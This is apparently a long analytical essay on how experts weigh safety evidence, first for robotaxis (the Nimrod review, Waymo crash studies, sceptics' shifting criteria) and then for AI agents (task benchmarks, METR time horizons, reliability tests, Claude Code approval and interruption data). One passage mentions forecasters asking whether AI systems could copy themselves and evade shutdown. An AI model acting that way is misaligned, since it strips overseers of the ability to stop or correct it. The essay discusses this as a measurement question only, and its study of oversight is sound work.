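On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, and that a competent safety case would have identified the danger.

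The Nimrod Review found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for more than thirty years, and had treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading the reports. The safety case would have been much the same whether or not the aircraft was safe, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1 and it should not have reassured anyone.

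Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers this a weakness of safety cases in general. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants them to look for ways it could be dangerous. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "risk cases" and make them much shorter.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed "eliminative argumentation", in which people writing a safety case list reasons why each claim might be false and gain confidence only by ruling them out. For the school bus, someone would ideally have listed "a remote agent might give wrong advice" before anyone tested the cameras. The method still depends on people thinking of the right reasons.

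In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman calls a review independent if the reviewers are competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular conclusion. ISO 26262, the car industry's older safety standard, requires at most a reviewer from another department, who may still hold stock options that become worthless if the launch is late. UL 4600 requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest and to have taken no part in the engineering. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit the reviewers' independence.

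QinetiQ was an outside company, so separation alone is not enough. Koopman would also ask whether the reviewers can veto a release. He argues that managers who need a favourable review to launch on time will be under pressure to fix the problems. That pressure could equally lead them to look for a lenient reviewer, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to choose the reviewer.

### Agreeing on the method first

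Researchers who compare crash rates can also look for support for a conclusion they favor, by choosing the benchmark, the area or the type of crash after seeing the numbers. The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) is meant to limit this. John Scanlon of Waymo wrote it with colleagues from universities, insurers and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Two of them were among the three researchers who later did a recount of Waymo's crashes for the institute.

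The checklist has fifteen recommendations on a study's validity, its transparency and how to interpret its results. It advises researchers to compare the cars with human drivers in similar places and conditions, count the same kinds of crash for both, and disclose their data and interests. Teoh and colleagues single out its advice to reconcile differences in crash reporting, as they did with their reasonable-person test. Open Plans would have avoided its retraction by checking that "serious injury" meant the same thing for professional drivers as for everyone else.

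Even a study that follows every recommendation leaves its researchers some choices. They can give up most of these by publishing their method before they see the results and promising to publish whatever they find, as is done in drug trials. The engineer's suspicious colleague raised his belief only from 20% to 24% after a favourable comparison, because companies choose what to release. If a prior agreement removed that suspicion, the same result would raise his belief to 56%, the same as the engineer's, even if the cars were no safer and had driven no more miles.

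Agreeing on a benchmark in advance restricts sceptics as well as developers. Cruise looked safer than human ride-hail drivers on one benchmark and more dangerous on another. If Cruise and its critics had chosen one before anyone counted the crashes, neither side could have switched to the other benchmark afterwards.

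## How sceptical experts revised or kept their views

Few sceptics of self-driving cars committed to a test of their views in advance, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks came close. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most other sceptics left only interviews, slides and testimony, so it is harder to tell whether they later changed what they believed, the threshold they set or how they defined self-driving.

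### Rodney Brooks and the meaning of "driverless"

Brooks had worked in AI and robotics for 42 years when he made his predictions, and he thought the industry's promises were far too optimistic. For most of them he named a year before which something would not happen. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, kept the original wording, so his forecasts for driverless taxis can be compared with events:

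| Forecast in January 2018 | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A service in one major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Services in 10 major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo was in 15 cities by November 2026, with cars used only as robotaxis |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Not yet |
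| A service in part of one major city that picks up and drops off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco by January 2025 |

On an ordinary reading, Brooks was right about the 10 cities, slightly too pessimistic about the first service and far too pessimistic about the last. He scores himself more generously because he doesn't accept that the cars are driverless.

In January 2024 Brooks refused to count Cruise's service in San Francisco, because Cruise had admitted that its staff intervened a few per cent of the time. He assumed the same of Waymo unless it said otherwise. A year later he conceded that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast for 2032 at the earliest. He still objected that remote staff helped the cars and that a Waymo would stop in fewer places than a human driver would. He also introduced the label "hemming and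 hawing" for achievements that look like the promised ones but depend on people behind the scenes.

In March 2025 Brooks made new forecasts in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He named Waymo and Zoox as the only American companies that mattered, and said the key metric would be the "human intervention rate", because it would determine whether they made a profit.

By January 2026 Brooks thought Waymo had a chance of succeeding. It had opened in the two cities it had promised for 2025, and he had taken about two dozen rides. But he had also stood in front of an empty Waymo three times to stop it squeezing past a FedEx truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back. He wrote that any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round. The San Francisco blackout in December 2025 gave him another reason to think the cars still needed too much help.

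The scorecard's section "What I Nearly Got Wrong" is about a Bitcoin forecast that he decided not to publish, and a section on what surprised him is about SpaceX's rocket launches. Neither mentions robotaxis.

In summer 2026, Brooks relaxed his definition of driverless taxis for only one forecast, that 50 big cities would not have them before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he explained that he had originally meant "really driverless" taxis. Since "the world has changed out from under me", he would now count services with remote operators, though not cars with a safety driver in a front seat. He called the forecast correct 18 months early because he expected Waymo to end 2026 in ten cities and couldn't see it reaching 50 in 2027.

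The best evidence that Brooks shifted his criteria in his own favour is that he relaxed his definition of "self-driving" where he expected to be right either way, but not for his 2032 forecast. Under the relaxed definition, that forecast would be wrong by about eight years. His original note on it referred to what "Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today", which concerns the service passengers get rather than who helps the car. He says that "self-driving" implicitly meant Level 4 and that remote help falls short of it. But SAE's levels depend on who is driving, and the car is still driving when a Waymo agent suggests a path.

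In Brooks's defence, the executives he contradicted had promised something else. People originally imagined a family car that would take them anywhere without further human input. Brooks counts three groups of people behind a Waymo: customer-service agents, remote staff who can tell it to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. All three matter to an investor who expected labour costs to disappear.

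Remote assistance already seems cheap, however, judging by Waymo's staffing figures. Its 70 agents on duty together work about one hour for every 340 miles the fleet drives. A taxi driver who averages 15 mph works about 23 times as much per mile. The comparison leaves out cleaners, tow trucks and the gig workers, who may cost more than the agents. If profit is the reason to watch the intervention rate, total hours of human work per mile would be a better measure.

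Brooks was right about the executives, but his table implied that San Francisco would have no driverless taxi service of this kind before 2032, and one was operating there by 2025. He now thinks better of Waymo's prospects, apparently because it kept its promises about new cities. Crash statistics had little influence on his view, since his main doubt was whether the cars could operate without human help.

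His forecast for 50 cities is also less secure than he thinks. Waymo went from five cities at the end of 2025 to 15 by November 2026, and tripling again would take it to 45. He will probably still be right, because only the 100 biggest cities count.

Forecasts of this kind favour a pessimist, because "no earlier than 2032" is wrong only if the event happens before then, and correct even if it never happens. Brooks gave few deadlines, and one of them was too optimistic about driverless cars. He predicted that a major city would ban human-driven cars from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now says that this forecast is in "grave danger".

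### Koopman's mileage figures

Philip Koopman's mileage requirement seems to have risen twentyfold in just over two years. In October 2023 he told San Francisco's county transportation authority that proof of saving lives "requires 100+ million miles" (Koopman, 2023). In 2024 his figure was 300 million miles without a death, and by January 2026 it was 2 billion. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by September 2025, so he might seem to raise the requirement whenever the company gets near it.

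The three figures are answers to different questions, though. The first was only a minimum, the second assumes no deaths, and the third allows for some. Still, a listener in 2023 could reasonably have thought that a little over 100 million miles would be enough. The expert could have prevented this by saying what result, at what mileage, would persuade him.

Koopman set his other conditions before the favourable data appeared. In March 2023, he asked which human should be the baseline in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023). *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* raises the same question and prefers "a reasonable human driver in comparable conditions" to an average one. In July 2023, he told Congress that following the industry's own standards was "the only viable way to get safety" (Koopman, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*).

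The following May, Koopman (2024) called being safer than human drivers overall "only a starting point". He added six conditions, including that the cars should not drive negligently or transfer risk to vulnerable people. He still held this view in June 2026, when the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026) advertised his talk arguing for meeting many constraints at once instead of optimising overall risk. The talk came a month before the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its recount of Waymo's crashes, so it doesn't show how he responded to the recount.

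Koopman has therefore kept his definition of "safe enough". A car that rarely crashes but drives past stopped school buses would still fail his test, as it would have in 2024. The drawback is that a car that fails one condition gets no credit for the injuries it prevents.

Koopman's opinion of Waymo as a business has improved. In 2024 he wrote that the company had made "impressive progress" in expanding, and that its slow start, which others had criticised, now looked smart. But in the same piece he called its claim to be saving lives "hype". In August 2026 Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* said that its cars were "already making roads safer", which is easier to defend than a claim about deaths.

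### Liu, Cummings and Shladover

Henry Liu told Zipper in January 2026 that he didn't have enough information to say whether Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers. But he was "quite confident" that researchers would eventually agree that self-driven trips are much safer. He believed in the technology, then, and had a high threshold for the evidence. He was also specific about what was missing, so his objections can be set against the study that the institute published six months later:

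| Liu's objection in January 2026 | What Teoh and colleagues did in July |
|---|---|
| There is no unbiased, transparent analysis | They did one, using Waymo's mileage |
| Waymo drives mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less | They excluded freeways but had no mileage by speed limit |
| The record combines several software versions | They combined them too |
| Nobody has run controlled experiments that account for weather and road conditions | They ran none |

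The study answers most of the first objection and part of the second. By his own standards, Liu should now be more confident but not yet satisfied.

Missy Cummings wanted to know how much the safety record depended on human help. Zipper reports that she also thought remote staff might have contributed to the stoppages during the blackout, and Waymo's explanation largely supported this. Crash studies don't measure human help, so she could accept all their figures and keep her view.

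In his best-known forecast, published in *Scientific American* in 2016, Steven Shladover wrote that cars able to drive themselves anywhere would not arrive until about 2075. Waymo's cars don't contradict this because they need a mapped area. In 2024, when Waymo's driverless sample in San Francisco was about a million miles, he and Chen judged the samples there too small for conclusions about safety. The institute later had 16 million miles from the same area. Using those miles to repeat his comparison with Uber's drivers would be a good test, because he chose the benchmark before the data existed.

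### What the insurance institute doubted in 2020

The institute's view of self-driving cars changed less than its figures suggest. In June 2020 it announced that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes, and in July 2026 it found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less than human drivers.

IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) examined more than 5,000 crashes serious enough to involve a tow and an ambulance call. The researchers assumed that if every car drove itself, the cars would avoid crashes caused only by failures of perception (23% of the total) and those involving an incapacitated driver (10%). The other two-thirds might still happen if the cars made the same choices as people, such as driving too fast because the passenger was in a hurry.

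Companies immediately objected that they had programmed their cars to prevent far more kinds of crashes than the institute assumed, according to Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Car Makers at Odds With Insurance Industry Study* (2020).

Waymo's record supports the companies, though only for Waymo's own cars. Its 68% reduction is about twice what the earlier study expected from better perception and sobriety alone. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because that study considered only serious crashes and assumed there were no human drivers on the road. If anything, this makes Waymo's result more impressive, since human drivers can still hit its cars. But the institute had also said that designing cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience would make the difference. Its reasoning holds up well, although its headline was too pessimistic.

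The institute had also published favourable results before. Teoh and colleagues compare their 68% with a 2017 study by two of the same authors, which found that Google's cars crashed 64% less than human drivers. They don't mention the 2020 study. The institute's estimate has barely changed in nine years, but the evidence is now much stronger. Its president, David Harkey, still told IIHS readers that the cars were safer than human drivers only "on a limited scale".

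Other critics accepted the result but wanted a higher safety standard than human driving. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), published the next day, takes this position in its headline. Without an earlier dated statement from such critics, nobody can tell whether they have raised their threshold or always wanted more.

In November 2026 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, was still rejecting Waymo's figures. The notes to its podcast episode *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026) relay complaints that Waymo's statistics leave out crashes with pedestrians and cyclists and rely on outdated configurations. The complaint about cyclists doesn't fit Waymo's dashboard, which lists injury crashes with them. The complaint about configurations is stronger, and is a version of the software-update problem. The episode also argues that nobody can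 fully verify an AI system in advance, so companies are in effect testing theirs on the public, an objection that no crash rate, however low, would answer.

### One record, two headlines

In January 2026 two writers looked at the same 127 million Waymo miles. David Zipper's article was headlined with the claim that we still don't know if robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Kelsey Piper replied that "we absolutely do know" that Waymos are safer. They agreed that deaths were too rare to settle the matter, and disagreed mostly about what the question was.

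Zipper asked about robotaxis in general, while Piper asked only about Waymo. She wrote in The Argument that his approach was like asking whether aeroplanes are safe without separating airliners from planes people build in their garages. Cities decide whether to allow a particular company, so her question is more useful to a city official. But a national law would cover every company, and the institute's spokesman had told Zipper there was too little data to judge Zoox or Tesla.

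Zipper gave most weight to deaths, and Piper to injuries and airbag deployments. Zipper also listed mistakes that people would rarely make, such as driving through an active crime scene. Piper asked how often such mistakes happen compared with the dangerous things that people do and Waymos don't.

Zipper was also concerned about total crashes, not only crashes per mile. If autonomous cars have 20% fewer crashes per mile but cheap rides increase driving by 30%, total crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the 20% figure. With the institute's 68% reduction, total driving would have to more than triple before crashes rose. Piper accepted that replacing train journeys with robotaxi rides could be dangerous, but thought this belonged in a separate debate.

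Zipper argued that speed limiters, smaller cars and better street design were cheaper ways to save lives. Piper answered that Waymo costs taxpayers nothing, so a city can allow it and build bike lanes as well. She is right that the two don't compete for money, but politicians may still use robotaxis as an excuse to put off unpopular street changes, as Zipper feared.

Zipper's summary said that nobody knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one. He was right about the industry as a whole but wrong about Waymo, because there was already plenty of evidence that its trips were less likely to end in a crash.

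According to Piper, he first wrote in his article that Americans drive 123 million miles per death, and Bloomberg later corrected the figure to 80 million. With the correction, Waymo's death rate by his method was 26% above the human rate instead of 94%, but his conclusion didn't change. Two fatal crashes were too few to support either percentage, so he wasn't necessarily being stubborn, but it suggests that the comparison had little to do with why he was unsure.

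Piper asked Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, whether Waymo was holding back any important crash data, and he could think of nothing obvious. He agreed that outside researchers would be more credible than Waymo's own, but told The Argument that "no one else has picked up the baton". The institute did its own research six months later, and the result supported Piper's view.

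### An optimist who lost his bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the opposite mistake to Brooks. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in 10 American cities by July 2023. He made similar bets about a dozen times because so many people disagreed with him, and he lost them. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), he wrote that he had put the probability at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. Looking back, he thought the evidence he had in 2016 justified only 30 to 40%.

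Losing alone shouldn't have changed his estimate that much. He had a 40% chance of losing if the right probability was 60%, and a 65% chance if it was 35%, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. Losing a dozen bets on the same event is no more evidence than losing one. Most of the change must have come from what he learned in the meantime about how slowly such projects go.

Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, about three years after his deadline. He rated his original judgement lower as a result, though he could have said that he was right about the technology and merely early.

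### Why forecasters seldom give way

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. For some forecasts, he asked experts beforehand how likely an outcome would be if their own view was right and if a rival view was right. He used the ratio of these likelihoods to calculate how much they should revise their views once the outcome was known. Experts whose forecasts failed usually revised their views much less than that. Tetlock catalogued their excuses, which included being "just off on timing". They also tended to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

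Some experts whose forecasts had failed said that the conditions for the forecast had never been met, or that an outside shock had upset it. Others said that it had almost come true, that politics was too unpredictable to judge anyone by, or that something unlikely had happened. Some defended their mistake by arguing that the opposite one would have been worse.

Brooks's reply that Waymo isn't really driverless is an example of the unmet-conditions argument. A safety engineer who wrongly doubted Waymo could reasonably call it the right mistake, since trusting a dangerous car may do more harm than delaying a safe one. Such arguments can be true, but Tetlock was suspicious of them because experts used them mainly after their forecasts failed, and rarely volunteered that a successful forecast had nearly been wrong.

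Experiments on "algorithm aversion" suggest another reason for resistance. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. One task was to predict how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

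This may help explain why a film of a stuck Waymo damages trust more than an equally common human mistake. However, the participants were not engineers judging a machine they understood. It would also be unfair to dismiss sceptics as averse to algorithms when they point to an informative mistake, such as a failed repair.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to directly measure persuasion about the risks of AI and other technologies. Its 2022 tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuasive ones, but this did little to bring the two groups' views closer together. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

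In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from about 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group's odds changed by a factor of about 1.3 at most, and the two groups' odds still differed by a factor of about 200. The best question they found for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

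None of the individual robotaxi sceptics described here has publicly reversed a view because of a crash comparison, although new crash data arrive every few months. Such frequent data should make it easier for them to revise their views than for sceptics whose questions can't be settled until 2100.

### Where minds moved

Experts' views changed most clearly when someone had made a dated prediction about an event that anyone could check. Christiano's prediction specified a number of cities and a deadline. Brooks's opinion of Waymo improved after it opened in the cities it had promised. Both changed their views gradually, and Christiano had lost confidence in his prediction years before the deadline.

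It also mattered whether the evidence addressed each expert's particular doubt. The institute's recount gave Liu some of the independent analysis he had asked for, but it didn't address Cummings's doubt about remote help and couldn't satisfy Koopman's other conditions. More miles of the same kind will do little to persuade Cummings or Koopman, but a published rate of requests for remote help or an outside review of Waymo's safety case might.

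A few public figures are not a representative sample of experts. Journalists look for people who disagree, and an engineer who has quietly changed her mind has little reason to give an interview. If 150 of 200 sceptical engineers had changed their minds, a reporter could still write an article quoting only the other 50. A survey that put the same questions to the same engineers every year would avoid this bias. It would need to ask separately how likely they think the cars are to be safer, how sure they would have to be before allowing the cars on the road, and what they mean by "safer".

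## Task scores and working records of AI agents

Some of the evidence about AI agents closely resembles the evidence about robotaxis. Researchers compare agents' work with that of professionals, developers log how often users step in, and companies have begun to publish agents' success rates on tasks delegated by their own staff. But most of these numbers measure how much an agent can do, while the argument over robotaxis has mostly been about how often they do harm.

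### Agents against freelancers

The closest thing to a human benchmark is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025 the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

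The best score on freelance projects rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. It was accurate in 2025 to say that agents could do almost no freelance work, but it no longer is. Fable 5.2 still falls short on 59% of projects, but a client can see that a logo is bad and reject it, so a failed project usually does far less harm than a crash.

The score may also make agents look further behind people than they are, because the professional's work sets the standard and so passes by definition. A second freelancer of equal skill would pass only about half the time on the same projects if judges never rated the two results as equal.

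Results were worse on a harder test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Part of the difference may be that freelance projects come with a brief, while employees often have to work out what their colleagues want.

### How long a task an agent can finish

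METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, where length is the time a task takes a person rather than the agent. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the same curve gives an 80% horizon.

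tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives both figures for GPT-5. The newest results come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. As Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at 50% success, and this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

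| Model | Date of estimate | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | roughly 3 to 7 hours |

The last figure is only an extrapolation that applies the ratios of the two earlier models to a 40-hour week. After METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026, its 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

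A 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliability because few people would leave an agent alone with work it gets wrong half the time. They might want a 99% success rate. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, compared with more than two hours at 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

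METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends have been similar. If so, reliability follows capability with a lag. Starting from half a minute in August 2025 and doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach an hour in about two years. This assumes the curve keeps its shape, which is doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

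An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could recognise the first third in advance could safely hand those tasks over, even though the average looks poor.

METR's usual tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. The November update added some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

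### Success on the job

A company's own records cover work that somebody wanted done, much as a robotaxi's service record covers trips that passengers wanted to take. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents were succeeding more often. The company released more data under the same title that November.

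*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An average across both kinds of task would hide this difference.

Those results are much weaker than METR's, where the best agents succeed on about 50% of tasks that take a person a week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found an even larger gap at 80% success. Naam estimated from benchmark scores that the best models of September should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When he compared results for the same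 models, the gaps shrank to 33-fold and 41-fold.

Naam criticises benchmarks for favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. He is probably right about the direction of the error, but its size is uncertain because his benchmark figures are estimates. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible even for a good human researcher, an objection he discusses.

A working record can also understate progress, because people delegate harder tasks as agents improve. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and its users give it nine easy tasks for every hard one. Its overall success rate is 75%. A better version succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, so users give it more hard tasks, until these make up 60% of the total. Its overall rate falls to 66%, although it is better at both kinds. Easier work has the opposite effect, so car companies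 could improve their disengagement figures by choosing easier roads.

Outsiders can check a little of this work. Epoch AI examined code in the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer working alone would have needed to write each accepted change. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours. But the estimates cover the combined work of the engineer and the agent, just as a Level 2 car's record reflects both the car and its driver, and they exclude any work that didn't reach the repository.

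When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. That is a reasonable motive, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't examine.

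### The same task, five times

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested the reliability of agents by having each one attempt every task five times. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service cases, such as changing a flight booking. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

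One measure of an agent's consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeeded, averaged over all tasks. Two agents that both succeed in 80% of runs can get very different scores. An agent that solves four-fifths of the tasks every time and fails the rest every time scores 1, while an agent that solves every task four times out of five scores 0.36.

The second agent is better if failures are obvious and harmless, because the user can try again. If its runs are independent, five attempts will include at least one success 99.97% of the time. The first agent is better if nobody checks the results, because users can learn which tasks not to give it. A consistent agent isn't necessarily a good one, since an agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency.

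Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' accuracy had risen substantially in 24 months, but their overall reliability had improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all in the general tasks. Agents usually coped with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

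The newer models' stated confidence had become more accurate on average, but on the general tasks it was no better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones. This is a serious weakness for unsupervised work, because an agent that can identify its likely failures can pass those cases to a person.

The study included only 26 customer-service cases, tried one software setup for each set of tasks, and used models that predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6. The newest agents may well be more consistent. But the researchers' point about supervision doesn't depend on particular models: an agent that unpredictably fails 10% of the time may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

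### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose a company runs its agent on 3,000 tasks and finds no failures. The zero-event formula used earlier for deaths divides 3 by 3,000, which gives 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than about 0.1% of tasks. If customers give it a million tasks a day, that limit still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, but 3,000 tasks are too few to establish that. The company would need 3 million clean runs to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

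The Princeton researchers' basic test had 955 runs per model, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 0.3%. Repeated runs of the same task also provide less evidence than runs of different tasks, because an agent that has solved a problem once will often solve it again, whether or not it can solve others.

AI agents have a large advantage over cars in testing because a company can run thousands of copies at once on a sealed computer system, where a mistake hurts nobody. If each run costs a dollar, 3 million runs cost $3 million, far less than a fleet of robotaxis. It is harder to find 3 million tasks that resemble what customers will ask for, and to check the results accurately enough to notice one failure in a million.

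### What approvals and interruptions measure

AI agents have no exact counterpart to disengagement reports, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes close. The company analysed how people use Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks for permission before each action. Users can instead let it act without asking and interrupt when something looks wrong.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier or newer users | Later or experienced users |
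|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff, August to December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. If the agent is scored like a test car, by how far it goes between interruptions, it goes about 20 turns with a new user and 11 with an experienced one, even though both may be using the same software. New users tend to approve each step beforehand, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users tend to let the agent run and step in when needed, and they may also attempt harder work.

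The fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff, from 5.4 to 3.3, is just as hard to interpret. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, or the staff may have learned to give it clearer instructions. They may have checked less because they trusted it more, which is sensible if earlier results were good, or they may have stopped paying attention. Interventions would fall by the same amount if the agent made as many mistakes as before but staff noticed only 61% of those they would once have caught.

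Anthropic reports that the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which is evidence of real improvement. But Anthropic had Claude judge whether each session succeeded, so a session would count as a success if both the user and Claude missed a mistake. A record of later corrections, such as code that engineers had to withdraw or repair within a month, would help distinguish the agent's skill from its users' inattention.

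Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop looking closely at what they are approving. The newsletter Resilient Cyber highlights the finding that users approve 93% of permission requests. That figure is almost useless without a count of the requests they should have refused. If 7% were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 93%, but so would someone who refused 7% at random. A company could test users' attention by occasionally inserting a harmless but plainly wrong request and recording how many users refuse it.

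Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A developer could reduce the number of questions by making the agent guess, as with a Waymo's requests for remote help.

Across Anthropic's business customers, about 73% of agent actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email. The 73% is an upper estimate, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% is reassuringly small, but at a million actions a day it would still amount to 8,000 irreversible actions.

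### Developers who felt faster

Many engineers judge coding agents by using them, so it matters whether the impressions they form are accurate. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested this with 16 developers who knew their projects well. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on.

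Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside forecasters were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers were also working on large projects they already understood, where AI could help least, so the result doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general. It does show that people can use a tool for weeks and be wrong about whether it saves them time. Personal experience is therefore weak evidence of speed, and even weaker evidence of reliability, because a user may never see a rare failure.

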